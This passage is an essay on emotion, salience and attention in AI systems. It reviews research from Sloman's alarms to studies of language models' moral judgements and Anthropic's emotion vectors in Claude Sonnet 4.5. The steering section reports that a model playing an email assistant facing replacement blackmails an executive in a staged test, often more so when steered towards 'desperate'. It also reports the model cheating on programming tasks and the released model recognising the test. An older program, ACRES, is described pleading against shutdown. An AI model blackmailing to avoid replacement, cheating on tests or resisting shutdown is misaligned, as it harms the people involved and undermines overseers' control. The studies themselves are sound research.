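Sloman therefore objects to programs with a component labelled "emotion" that checks for certain conditions and sets a variable called "angry" or "surprised". In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), he compares them to definitions of salt by its appearance and behaviour rather than its chemical structure. He has written a shallow program himself, with simulated robots that can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, but he uses it only to teach programming. He argues that an emotion such as humiliation requires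 an architecture that a newborn baby may lack, however upset it looks.

Sloman and Simon disagree about what emotion contributes. For Simon, emotion is the interruption itself, so it is useful whenever someone jumps out of the way of a car. In Sloman's earlier account, the alarms and the filter provide the benefit, and an emotional state is one in which insistent thoughts tend to divert attention, whether or not they should. He therefore rejected Damasio's view that intelligence needs emotion.

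If Sloman is right, the causal claim about emotion needs revising, because quick alarms would direct people's attention to what matters and emotions would be a side effect of having such alarms. But the dispute is partly about what the word "emotion" means. The neighbour's unease in the meeting made her look up once and then went away. Most people would call it an emotion, though she hardly lost control of her attention. By 2001, Sloman himself counted startle and other reactions from simple mechanisms as "primary" emotions, which brings him closer to Simon.

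### The database that disliked waiting

The psychologist Nico Frijda and Jaap Swagerman took a different approach in ACRES, a program they described in 1987. According to Moffat, Frijda and Phaf's *Analysis of a model of emotions*, ACRES lets a user look things up in a database and has a ranked list of concerns. The most important is to stay in operation, followed in order by receiving prompt, accurate and varied input from the user, answering queries, and turning a debugging display on and off.

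When a user types too slowly, ACRES prints a complaint in capital letters. If he stays slow, it gradually withdraws his access to the database. It responds to a shutdown command with a plea to reconsider. In one session, a user kept entering the same command to see whether he could bore it. When he asked which emotions it had last experienced, it listed self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 and disgust at 79.

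ACRES has emotional language, which the nursemaid lacks, but it sets priorities much more crudely. It can't treat one situation as more urgent than another. If a user rapidly repeats a command, it praises him for speed and scolds him for monotony at the same time. It can also switch from anger to happiness in a moment, partly because it has almost no memory. Its four most important concerns produce "emotional" responses and the other two do not, only because the programmers chose to divide them that way. Moffat and colleagues accept that ACRES therefore has no principled distinction between emotion and other motivation. Beaudoin and Sloman made much the same criticism of Frijda's theory.

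The complaints still seemed to make users type faster. People evidently respond to emotional wording even when a very simple mechanism produces it, so such wording is poor evidence that a program or a language model has anything like an interrupt.

### Who sets the alarms

Alarms set priorities in the simulated nursemaid, though nobody has any reason to think the system feels anything. Sloman thinks that feeling an emotion also requires mechanisms for self-monitoring. Boden distinguishes an emotion's role in scheduling actions, which a program can model, from the conscious experience of the emotion. She says nobody understands that experience well enough to tell whether a computer could have it.

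However, the simulated nursemaid's motives interrupt it, hold its attention and incline it to act, which is much of what emotions do for people, so it is not affectless in the stronger sense. It therefore does not show that a busy agent could manage without anything that functions like an emotion, and Simon's argument about the queue suggests that such an agent could not.

Beaudoin and Sloman drew up the list of problems that the nannies report and the rules for how insistent each one is, so the nursemaid didn't discover for itself that ditches are dangerous. They also specified that, other things being equal, it should prefer older, faster and healthier babies. That is harmless in a simulation, but a human nurse who followed the same rule would leave the sickest child until last. The alarms would work as intended, and nothing in the design would detect the mistake.

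People do not choose most of their alarms either, but experience can change them, as it does for Simon's cyclist. Beaudoin and Sloman suggest that a more advanced nursemaid could learn its own rules for assessing motives. It would still need a way to tell good results from bad ones, and the designers would have to supply at least the first version.

The regress objection to de Sousa's theory also applies to interrupts. The nanny sends its signal because someone has already decided that ditches matter and what distance counts as too close, so the interrupt only applies that earlier judgement.

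But the designers made the judgement once, in advance, and the nursemaid only has to measure a distance when the simulation runs. Its measurements may raise many false alarms, as long as it can dismiss them later. An agent can also do well without monitoring everything. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* describes a simulated agent that was very successful even though it ignored significant parts of a complex and hostile environment while it pursued more important goals.

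This reply stops the regress, but it works less well against Ransom's objection that emotions don't help people recognise what context they are in. The nursemaid has only one context, and its designers knew in advance what could go wrong there. If somebody covered the ditches with boards, the nannies would still report babies near the edge, and if a fire broke out, they would have no signal for it.

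## Testing whether language models pick out what matters

Beaudoin and Sloman decided what would alarm the nursemaid, but a language model learns what to treat as important from text and from people's ratings of its answers. Researchers therefore have to test a model to see what it picks out, usually by giving it a short written case and asking what someone should do. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that whoever wrote the case has already done much of the picking out, which they call pre-highlighting.

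### What a test case gives away

Suppose a researcher wants to turn the meeting about the delivery date into a test. She might write: "A manager humiliates a working mother in front of her colleagues by mocking her hours. Should one of them speak up for her, or stay silent to protect his own position?" A good answer would reveal little about a model's ability to find what matters, because these two sentences contain hardly anything else. Kilov and colleagues describe five editorial moves that produce such a case:

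1. The writer keeps only details whose moral importance is obvious. The mother's hours stay in, and the distance from her pen to the window goes.
2. The writer uses morally loaded words. "Humiliates" already condemns the joke, whereas a neutral account would just quote it.
3. The writer frames the situation as a dilemma, usually ending with a choice between two actions. The model then knows that there is something to decide and what the options are.
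4. The writer leaves out things that attract attention without mattering, such as the bang of the radiator.
5. The writer relies on the reader's expectation that people mention only what is relevant, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of ordinary conversation.

The fifth move is very hard to undo. If the researcher puts the radiator back in, a cooperative reader may wonder why she mentioned it. People in the actual room wouldn't, because nobody there mentioned it. A model that treats an odd detail as important may therefore be following a sensible rule about conversation. So even a cluttered case is easier than a real situation in some ways and more misleading in others.

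According to Kilov and colleagues, the vast majority of moral tests for language models use prepackaged cases. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review by Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar, makes a similar criticism of the field. Saver's tests of Elliot had the same weakness.

Many tests also ask only for a verdict and count how often it matches people's. Kilov and colleagues compare this to testing a program's mathematics by how well it predicts people's answers, which would reward the program for repeating their mistakes. A model could also give the verdict most people give on the meeting without registering that the colleague stopped talking.

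### Published cases and new ones

Kilov and colleagues therefore asked models to list up to five morally relevant features of each case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered and say what else it would help to know, as well as recommending an action. In their first experiment, they gave six models 12 published cases. One was the dilemma about stealing a drug for a dying wife, which Saver had put to Elliot and which was very probably in the models' training data.

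Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks, such as identifying the morally salient features and weighting them. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each model, with the public's answers fixed at zero. An answer from a model with score *β* should be chosen over one from the public with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*β*). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying features, so its answer would be chosen about 58 per cent of the time.

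For the second experiment, the researchers wanted stories that no model had seen and that contained fewer clues to the moral problem. They chose 30 from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o edit them to remove loaded words and add irrelevant details, and asked a moral philosopher to pick the best 12. In one, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a home that wants to adopt. Boxes and bags cover the floors. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is not suitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect, and it includes irrelevant details such as the warm day, Ethan being tall and a passing train.

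With 586 new judges, the models lost their lead on identifying features. The percentages here are the win rates against the public that the scores imply:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
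| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighting the features. But no model did worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion, which suggests that the new cases made the important features harder to find but not much harder to reason about. That would fit well with the complaint about pre-highlighting.

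However, the two sets of cases differ in several ways. The first set was public and the second wasn't, so some of the models' early lead may have come from memory. The judges were also different people, mostly North American in the first experiment and mostly British in the second. To show that pre-highlighting made the difference, the researchers would have had to write two versions of each new case, one with the five moves and one without.

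The comparison also favoured people. Four to six members of the public answered each published case, and the researchers used only the best of their answers, but they used each model's first answer. This can't easily explain why the models did worse on the second set, since the researchers selected human answers for both sets. But it means Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost to an unusually good human answer rather than a typical one. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on cases it had edited.

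The judges' verdicts are also open to doubt. On average, 73 per cent of those who compared the same two answers agreed on the winner. But each comparison in the second experiment had only about nine judges, and if nine judges chose at random, the majority would average 64 per cent. The judges also showed no preference for professional philosophers' answers over the public's on any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not help people notice what matters in everyday life, or the judges may not have recognised what the philosophers had added. If they didn't, they may have missed things in the models' answers too.

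The scores also don't show what a losing answer got wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have overlooked the children, included the train, or written in a style the judges disliked. Developers have since replaced all six models with much stronger ones, so the experiment is now more useful as a criticism of easy tests than as a measure of what models can do.

### A thousand cases with noise

Largely the same group reached a more optimistic conclusion in July 2026, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues). They introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases, and a way to score answers without human judges. They reasoned that if a distractor doesn't change what is morally at stake, a model that picks out the right features should list the same ones with or without it.

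GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which cover themes such as harm, cheating and betrayal in settings from the family to society. In one, the Patel family meets every New Year to read a letter from the eldest relative and divide up the care of older family members. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency to provide the care, because the ritual tends to leave the same women with the unpaid work. Her father thinks the ritual holds the family together.

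The researchers added noise in five ways. They put a pleasant story, a neutral story, an unpleasant story or an unrelated conversation before the case, or they added irrelevant details to the case itself, such as a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass. They then asked eight models, all released between February and April 2026, to list the morally relevant features.

To compare two lists, they used a separate program that turns each feature into a long string of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get similar strings. The similarity between two features is the cosine of the angle between their strings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Each feature in one list gets the similarity of its closest match in the other, and the score is the average. Suppose a model lists the features in the rows below for Anika's original case and those in the columns for the noisy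 version (the figures are invented):

| | Unfair burden on women | Care of elderly relatives | Anika's job as a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's unpaid work | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Relatives' need for care | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Respect for tradition | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The closest matches for the original features are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.70, which average 0.84. In the other direction, they are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.65, which average 0.82.

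The eight models' average scores across the five kinds of noise ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Kilov and colleagues set a floor for each model by measuring the average similarity of its lists for pairs of unrelated cases, and these floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Each of the eight models stayed at least about 0.15 above its floor under every kind of noise. A much smaller and older model fell to about the floor in several conditions, so the method can detect when noise badly disrupts a model's lists.

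It may not detect smaller failures, because an average can stay high while one feature in three disappears. The scores in the invented example fall within the range that the eight models achieved, yet the noise made the model drop the family's tradition, which is half of what Anika's case is about, and add her job, a detail from the noise.

Kilov and colleagues do not report how similar two lists are when a model sees the same clean case twice, and without that figure we cannot tell how many features real models lost. Even those two lists would not score 1, because models vary their answers from one run to the next. If they scored 0.85, a score of 0.85 with noise would mean that the noise had no effect. If they scored 0.90, and a lost feature scored about 0.60, then a score of 0.85 with noise would mean that about one feature in six had lost its match, because (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (0.90 − 0.60)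 is one sixth. The researchers could have checked this, since they collected three answers to each version of a case, but they merged the three into a single list. Merging also hides any feature that noise made a model miss in only one or two of its three answers.

In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, the noise changed how many features the model listed. Kilov and colleagues think it mostly affected how finely the models divided up the same content, but they acknowledge that some changes might be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect.

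They also warn that a model could pass by giving a generic list. If it answered every case with "harm, fairness, duty and consequences", noise would change nothing and it would score 1. But its lists for unrelated cases would also be identical, so its floor would be 1 too. The eight models' floors were much lower than their scores, which is good evidence that their lists were about the particular cases. It is harder to rule out a model that always overlooks the same thing. If it never mentioned the women's unpaid work, with or without the clock, it would look perfectly stable. To show that the models do well on clean cases, the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people, which all used other cases and mostly tested older models.

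MORPH-1K also leaves most of the pre-highlighting in place. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 for "a clear moral tension" and, when there were too many cases, kept those with the strongest moral vocabulary. They added irrelevant details without changing the original wording, so the noisy version of Anika's case still ends by spelling out her dilemma. This noise reverses the fourth editorial move and little else, whereas the new cases of 2025 also removed loaded words. The later result shows that recent models can ignore a ticking clock when someone has described the moral problem clearly. They may well be able to do more, but testing that would require cases like Ethan's.

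### Stories that should not matter

The stories in MORPH-1K came from an earlier experiment with a more worrying result. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) selected 30 short narratives that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. In one pleasant story, "you" have a picnic with someone you love. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo, and in an unpleasant one, a filthy, drunken man grabs your sleeve at a railway station. The researchers removed stories about events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their usual duties.

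After each story came the word "Later" and a choice between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule. In 687 of the choices, the right action was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring them. The models had to answer A or B straight away. The table gives the average probability that they chose the action that followed the rule:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
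|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Most of the fall in the first row, which Shaw and colleagues emphasise and put at over 30 per cent, has little to do with emotion. A story about brushing hair lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score to 75.7 per cent, and the story about the drunken man lowered it by only another nine points. Any irrelevant text seems to lower this model's score. Qwen3-4B provides better evidence of an emotional effect, because neutral stories did not lower its score and unpleasant ones lowered it by almost 13 points. The first three models are very small by current standards. The much larger GPT-4.1 lost about one point.

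In a second test, the models judged whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong. Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "wrong" rose from 12 per cent to 33 per cent after unpleasant stories and to 17 per cent after neutral ones. GPT-4.1 also became slightly harsher, but more so after neutral stories than after unpleasant ones. The questions averaged 57 characters and the stories 941, so the models read about sixteen times as much irrelevant text as relevant text.

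The third test used 250 longer posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and the results were less consistent. Shaw and colleagues report that unpleasant stories generally made models more disapproving, and verdicts that everyone was at fault became more common. Yet Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming the poster fell from 49 per cent with no story to 22 per cent after neutral stories and 12 per cent after unpleasant ones, which is hard to explain as the effect of a bad mood.

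In this test the models also gave reasons, and the researchers used another program to identify the broad moral values in those reasons, such as care or fairness. These values hardly changed, even where the verdicts did. If that holds more generally, a distractor can change a model's verdict without changing which considerations it mentions, and the lists in MORPH-1K could stay stable while verdicts on the same cases changed.

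In the first test, the models may have been predicting behaviour rather than making moral judgements. The question was which action "you" would take after an unpleasant experience. When the researchers let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it sometimes considered how such an experience was likely to affect someone's behaviour, for instance by putting them in a bad mood. The model was first trained to predict text, and this reasoning is a reasonable way to predict what a character in a story will do next, but a poor way to decide whether to help the victim of a car accident.

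Reasoning still helped. On a sample of 50 choices after unpleasant stories, Qwen3-4B followed the rule 88 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once and 98 per cent when it could reason first. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context worked less reliably, helping Qwen3-4B but not Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B. Larger models in the same family were not always harder to distract, partly because the smallest ones were already close to guessing without a story. A version of Gemma with about a fifteenth as many parameters as Gemma-3-4B chose the right action 49 per cent of the time with no story and 50 per cent with an unpleasant one.

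### Whether people do any better

Shaw and colleagues took their idea from psychology, where "incidental" emotion means emotion unrelated to the matter at hand. They cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Those experiments measured helping, as Darley and Batson's did, and a person near a lawnmower might fail to help because they noticed less. Some of the other studies they cite measured how easily people are disgusted, not the effect of disgusting them just before they judge an unrelated case.

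In 2015, the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments in which researchers exposed people to something disgusting before or while they made moral judgements. Disgust made the judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means that someone from the disgusted group would be harsher than someone from the other group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. There were signs that studies finding little or no effect had gone unpublished, and when Landy and Goodwin allowed for this, the effect disappeared.

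So people are probably harder to sway with irrelevant disgust than Qwen3-4B is with unpleasant stories. The comparison is rough, because Shaw and colleagues did not give people the same stories and cases as the model, and reading about a smell is different from smelling it. Even so, it would be wrong to excuse the small models by saying that people are just as bad.

Landy and Goodwin's result is also a problem for the view that moral verdicts simply express whatever a person is feeling at the time. It is much less of a problem for de Sousa's theory, in which an emotion picks out features of the situation it is about, as Joan's compassion is about the woman with the bags. A bad smell in the carriage might spoil Joan's journey without making the woman's discomfort any more or less noticeable.

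### Screams and relatives

Some emotional details do seem relevant to the case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on such details, using harder dilemmas from the same collection as Shaw and colleagues' first test. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One modified version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams on a recording, and a third makes the hostages your family.

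Each model answered each version 60 times, with the wording of the question and the order of the options varied. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The changes to the dilemmas made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and models that initially followed the rule strictly shifted about as much as the others. On average, models responded most to the stated consequences, then to the emotional descriptions, then to closeness.

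In a survey of 132 people, the order was reversed:

| Change to the dilemma | Increase in people's willingness to break the rule |
|---|---|
| The people at risk are close to you | 12.2 points |
| Vivid description of suffering | 10.5 points |
| Benefits stated outright | 8.3 points |

The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the order may not be reliable. If it is, a plausible explanation is that a learner that knows suffering and family only from text gives more weight to benefits that are stated outright. Screams still clearly affected the models' answers. Writers describe screams to move their readers, and they also describe how readers act when they are moved, so a model could learn this response without feeling anything.

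It is unclear how strongly a model *should* respond to these changes. Many people think they owe more to family than to strangers, but it is more doubtful that the screams should matter. Anyone who knows that a gang is holding hostages can already assume the hostages are terrified, so the recording may make the case more vivid without adding a reason to break the rule. All three changes also favour breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer did not try a vivid description of the gang leader's death, which a model that responds to suffering in general should treat as a reason against breaking it. They also did not try adding irrelevant details of similar length. Given the results with Llama-3.2-3B, that would have been a useful check that the models were responding to the meaning of the additions and not just to extra text.

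Sauter and Schirmer could also adjust these responses in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded its internal activity on each dilemma with and without an added detail, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had made the model more likely to break the rule. Adding this average to the model's activity as it ran strengthened its response to such details, and subtracting it removed or even reversed that response. Scores on general tests fell by one to three percentage points. A developer could therefore make a legal assistant less responsive to family ties and a personal assistant more responsive, but someone would still have to decide how responsive each should be.

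### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they set different tasks. The models in MORPH-1K had to list features, and their lists stayed fairly stable. Shaw and colleagues mostly asked for choices and verdicts, which changed in small models even when the values cited in the reasons stayed the same. People can show the same gap between listing and choosing, as Elliot did when he could list good options but not choose one.

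A model's size and whether it can reason before answering probably matter as well, though the evidence for each is thin. The models that irrelevant stories affected badly had about four billion parameters or fewer and had to answer at once. GPT-4.1 also had to answer at once, but its answers barely changed, so a large model may not need to reason in order to ignore an irrelevant story. The models in MORPH-1K were mostly large, and the researchers set all of them to reason at length, so their stability is unsurprising. But Sauter and Schirmer found that letting models reason made little difference to how they responded to consequences, screams and relatives. This may be because reasoning helps a model discard irrelevant details, whereas a threat to your family is relevant.

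None of this explains away the results on the new cases from 2025, the only ones here that made models look for moral features the wording did not make obvious. Three of the six models did about as well as the best human answers, and all six are now out of date, so current models might do very well. Nobody has shown that they do, but it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could write cases like Ethan's with and without loaded words, and with and without irrelevant details, then give every version to the same models, with and without time to reason. They would need to ask about each version more than once to measure how much the answers vary between runs, and have people agree beforehand on what a good answer must mention. Even then, they would be asking the models outright what matters, which is easier than noticing it unprompted, as someone would have to do to notice the children while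 inspecting a home for a cat.

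## Emotion representations inside a language model

Asking a model what matters in a case hints that something does. Researchers can avoid giving this hint by recording a model's internal activity while it handles an ordinary request. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found patterns of activity that correspond to emotions, and showed that strengthening or weakening these patterns changes what the model does.

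### How the researchers found the patterns

At each step of its calculation, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a position in space, and the difference between two lists as a direction. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction, which they call an emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words.

For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The stories could not name the emotion, so a nervous character might keep wiping his palms on his jeans. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activity and took averages:

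vector for "afraid" = average activity in stories about fear − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories share and leaves what is distinctive about fear. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in unemotional conversations. The vector counts as active at a point in a text to the extent that the model's activity there lies in the vector's direction.

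Similar emotions had similar vectors, which Sofroniew and colleagues do not find surprising. They add that the same method could find a vector for hunger. The vectors therefore show only that the model represents concepts of emotions, and a person can understand fear without being afraid. To find out whether a vector functions at all like fear, researchers have to look at when it becomes active and what it changes.

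### When only the dose changes

In the test most directly relevant to salience, a user tells the model how many milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol they have just taken for back pain. The researchers changed only the number. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

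To produce this result, the model had to combine the number 8,000 with the drug and with what it had learned about overdoses. Emotional wording cannot explain the result, because the wording stayed the same. The number alone is not alarming either, since 8,000 would be an ordinary number of steps to walk in a day.

In a second, even more convincing version, the user feels great, reports that all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The model's early layers showed no systematic difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose even though the user sounded delighted, so it was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. By contrast, Shaw and colleagues' distractors changed the emotional tone of a case without changing what was at stake.

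The test has two limits. The model may have learned this particular danger from the many texts about overdoses. The message also contains little besides the dose, so the test shows that the model evaluates a fact, but not that it can pick one out from many.

Another example comes closer to showing an emotion representation picking out what matters. A user describes a mobile game in marketing language, mentions a group of young, lower-income players who spend heavily on its chance-based features, and asks how to maximise their engagement. The "angry" vector was active as the model reasoned about the harm to these players. But it was active on sentences where the model was already calling the request concerning, so the activation may have followed the recognition of harm instead of helping to produce it. The researchers found the example by searching for transcripts in which particular vectors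 were especially active, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What steering changes

To test what the vectors do, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activity or subtracted them, much as Sauter and Schirmer did with their averages. Researchers call this steering. One test used a staged scenario in which the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers steered with a vector about 5 per cent as large as the model's typical activity:

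| Steering | How often the model blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version showed signs of recognising the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone in it. The figures therefore show that the vectors can affect a serious decision, but they don't measure how likely the released model is to blackmail someone.

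A good or bad mood alone would not explain these results. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Weak steering towards anger made it more common, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then contained few moral reservations. Without steering, the model usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead.

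That last result suggests that the vectors may affect which considerations come up, as well as what the model does about them. So does an example in which a user believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model questioned the belief and said the fear was worth addressing. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it praised the user's gift and raised no doubts. With that vector weakened, it questioned the belief again but didn't mention the fear.

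These are only single replies, and the researchers scored such replies for flattery and harshness, not for what they mentioned. But if the pattern held across many replies, it would be good evidence that something like affection helps the model treat a person's fear as worth mentioning, and that too much of it hides the fact that the person is mistaken.

Steering towards "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. The rate rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In one case, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated, so a state that resembles an emotion affected its behaviour without showing in its language. By contrast, the database program ACRES used emotional language with very little behind it.

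### Whose emotion it is, and how long it lasts

The model uses the same emotion vectors for the user, for the assistant it plays and for characters in stories, so the "desperate" vector can represent someone else's desperation, unlike a person's own feeling of desperation. In one blackmail transcript, the vector became strongly active when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his secret, and it was active again when Alex, the assistant the model was playing, had seven minutes left to act.

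Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors in the model for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other person in the conversation. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since both also appeared in conversations between two invented people. An active vector therefore does not by itself show whose emotion the model is representing.

This matters for the dose test, in which the researchers took their measurements just before the model's reply. Vector activity at that point predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (a correlation of .87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (.59). So the "afraid" vector may have helped produce a worried answer as well as represented the danger, and human fear arguably does both too.

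The vectors also represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a vector that stays active throughout a character's mood. They trained a classifier to detect lasting moods. It did well on new conversations similar to its training data, but the passages it responded to most in ordinary documents had little emotional content.

Emotional context early in a conversation can affect a model's emotion representations later on. In one test, a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector was more active during the description if the marriage was going well. The difference was greatest near the start of the description, then shrank, and was pronounced again just before the reply. The model may be recovering the emotion from the earlier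 text each time it needs it.

### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that these findings fall short of emotion. They think emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how someone deals with it. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and gets ready to act, and these changes last for a while. They find partial support for the first function in Claude, but they think its emotion vectors influence what it writes without reorganising anything. They do not treat the model's lack of a body, or its possible lack of feelings, as ruling out emotion.

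Goldenberg and Gross find only partial support for the first function because human emotions do not seem to have consistent signatures in the brain. They therefore think a single, consistent vector for fear looks more like a concept of fear than like fear itself. This argument is fairly weak, because averaging 1,200 stories always yields a single vector, however much the individual cases differ. They also allow that a crowd could have an emotion, so it is odd for them to expect a machine to vary in the way that brains do.

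A stronger objection concerns appraisal, which depends on the person as well as the event. Sonnet 4.5 shows something a little like this. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model the same prompts before and after Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. After the training, the vectors for "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The vectors' activity therefore depends partly on the model's training, not just on the prompt. It is much less clear whether this amounts to the model having concerns of its own.

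On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the model is "computationally fixed in its structure". The model performs the same sequence of operations for each word, whatever the subject. But this doesn't rule out an emotion vector redirecting attention, because the attention weights depend on the content.

Suppose two phrases from Alex's emails, "seven minutes left" and "my marriage", each have a score of 0, so the model gives each a weight of 0.5. If an active "desperate" vector raised the first phrase's score to 1, that phrase's weight would rise to exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 0.73, and the second phrase's weight would fall to about 0.27. The model would perform the same operations but draw more on the deadline and less on the harm to Kyle. A fixed calculation can therefore narrow attention, although these numbers are invented and real models combine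 many such weights.

The model can also reorganise its processing through its own output, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. Once it has written that it has only seven minutes, that sentence can affect everything that follows. The model can't speed up the calculation for a single word, but it can write less before it acts. Researchers could test the claim about speed by counting the words of reasoning before a decision, with and without steering.

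The claim that the vectors do not shift motivation is hard to reconcile with another of the experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, and rated each activity on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. A gain of that size would raise its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50 to about 77 per cent. Steering towards "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce that chance to about 15 per cent.

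Goldenberg and Gross could reply that a real change in motivation has to last. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers kept adding the vector for as long as the model ran, so the results don't show how long the model would have stayed "desperate" on its own. Goldenberg and Gross's objection is therefore much stronger as a demand for evidence of lasting change than as an argument that the model's design rules such change out.

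### Whether emotion redirects attention in practice

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that parts of the attention mechanism may favour an option because of the emotion vectors active on it. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, measured a model's attention as it read passages with different emotional tones. A separate program could identify a passage's tone from the attention weights with 86 per cent accuracy. Attention was more spread out for excited and angry passages and more concentrated for sad and disgusted ones. Fear fell in between, so it did not produce the narrowing that Goldenberg and Gross describe in people.

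Accuracy also varied with tone. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about neutral passages but only 31 per cent of those about angry ones. However, the passages were different texts by human writers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of emotion from other differences between them. Angry writing may be harder to follow or use different kinds of sentence.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) found in *From Encoding to Generation* that when a small Llama model replied to people describing emotional experiences, each emotion-related word in their messages received on average 1.89 times as much attention as each of the other words. The other words presumably include many like "the" and "of", which carry little information, so a fairer comparison would be with unemotional words that matter just as much to the message. As Bollepally and colleagues say, attention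 weights also do not show that the emotional words affected the reply.

A better experiment would keep the text the same, strengthen the "afraid" vector, and measure whether the attention weights change. Researchers would then have to check whether the model relied on different facts as a result. Together, these steps would test Goldenberg and Gross's claim directly and be the closest equivalent in a language model to frightening someone and recording where they look.

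### Emotional and moral concepts

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, used a different method, which breaks a model's activity into many simpler parts. They found features related to emotion in three smaller models. Features for grammar appeared first, then features for topics and events, and features for emotion last. This order fits the point that something must register a silence before anyone can feel uneasy about it. But each prompt ended by asking for the emotion, and the researchers recorded the activity just before the answer, so the emotion features may have come last because the model was preparing its answer. Removing some of the emotion features did change how strongly the model favoured the matching emotion as its answer.

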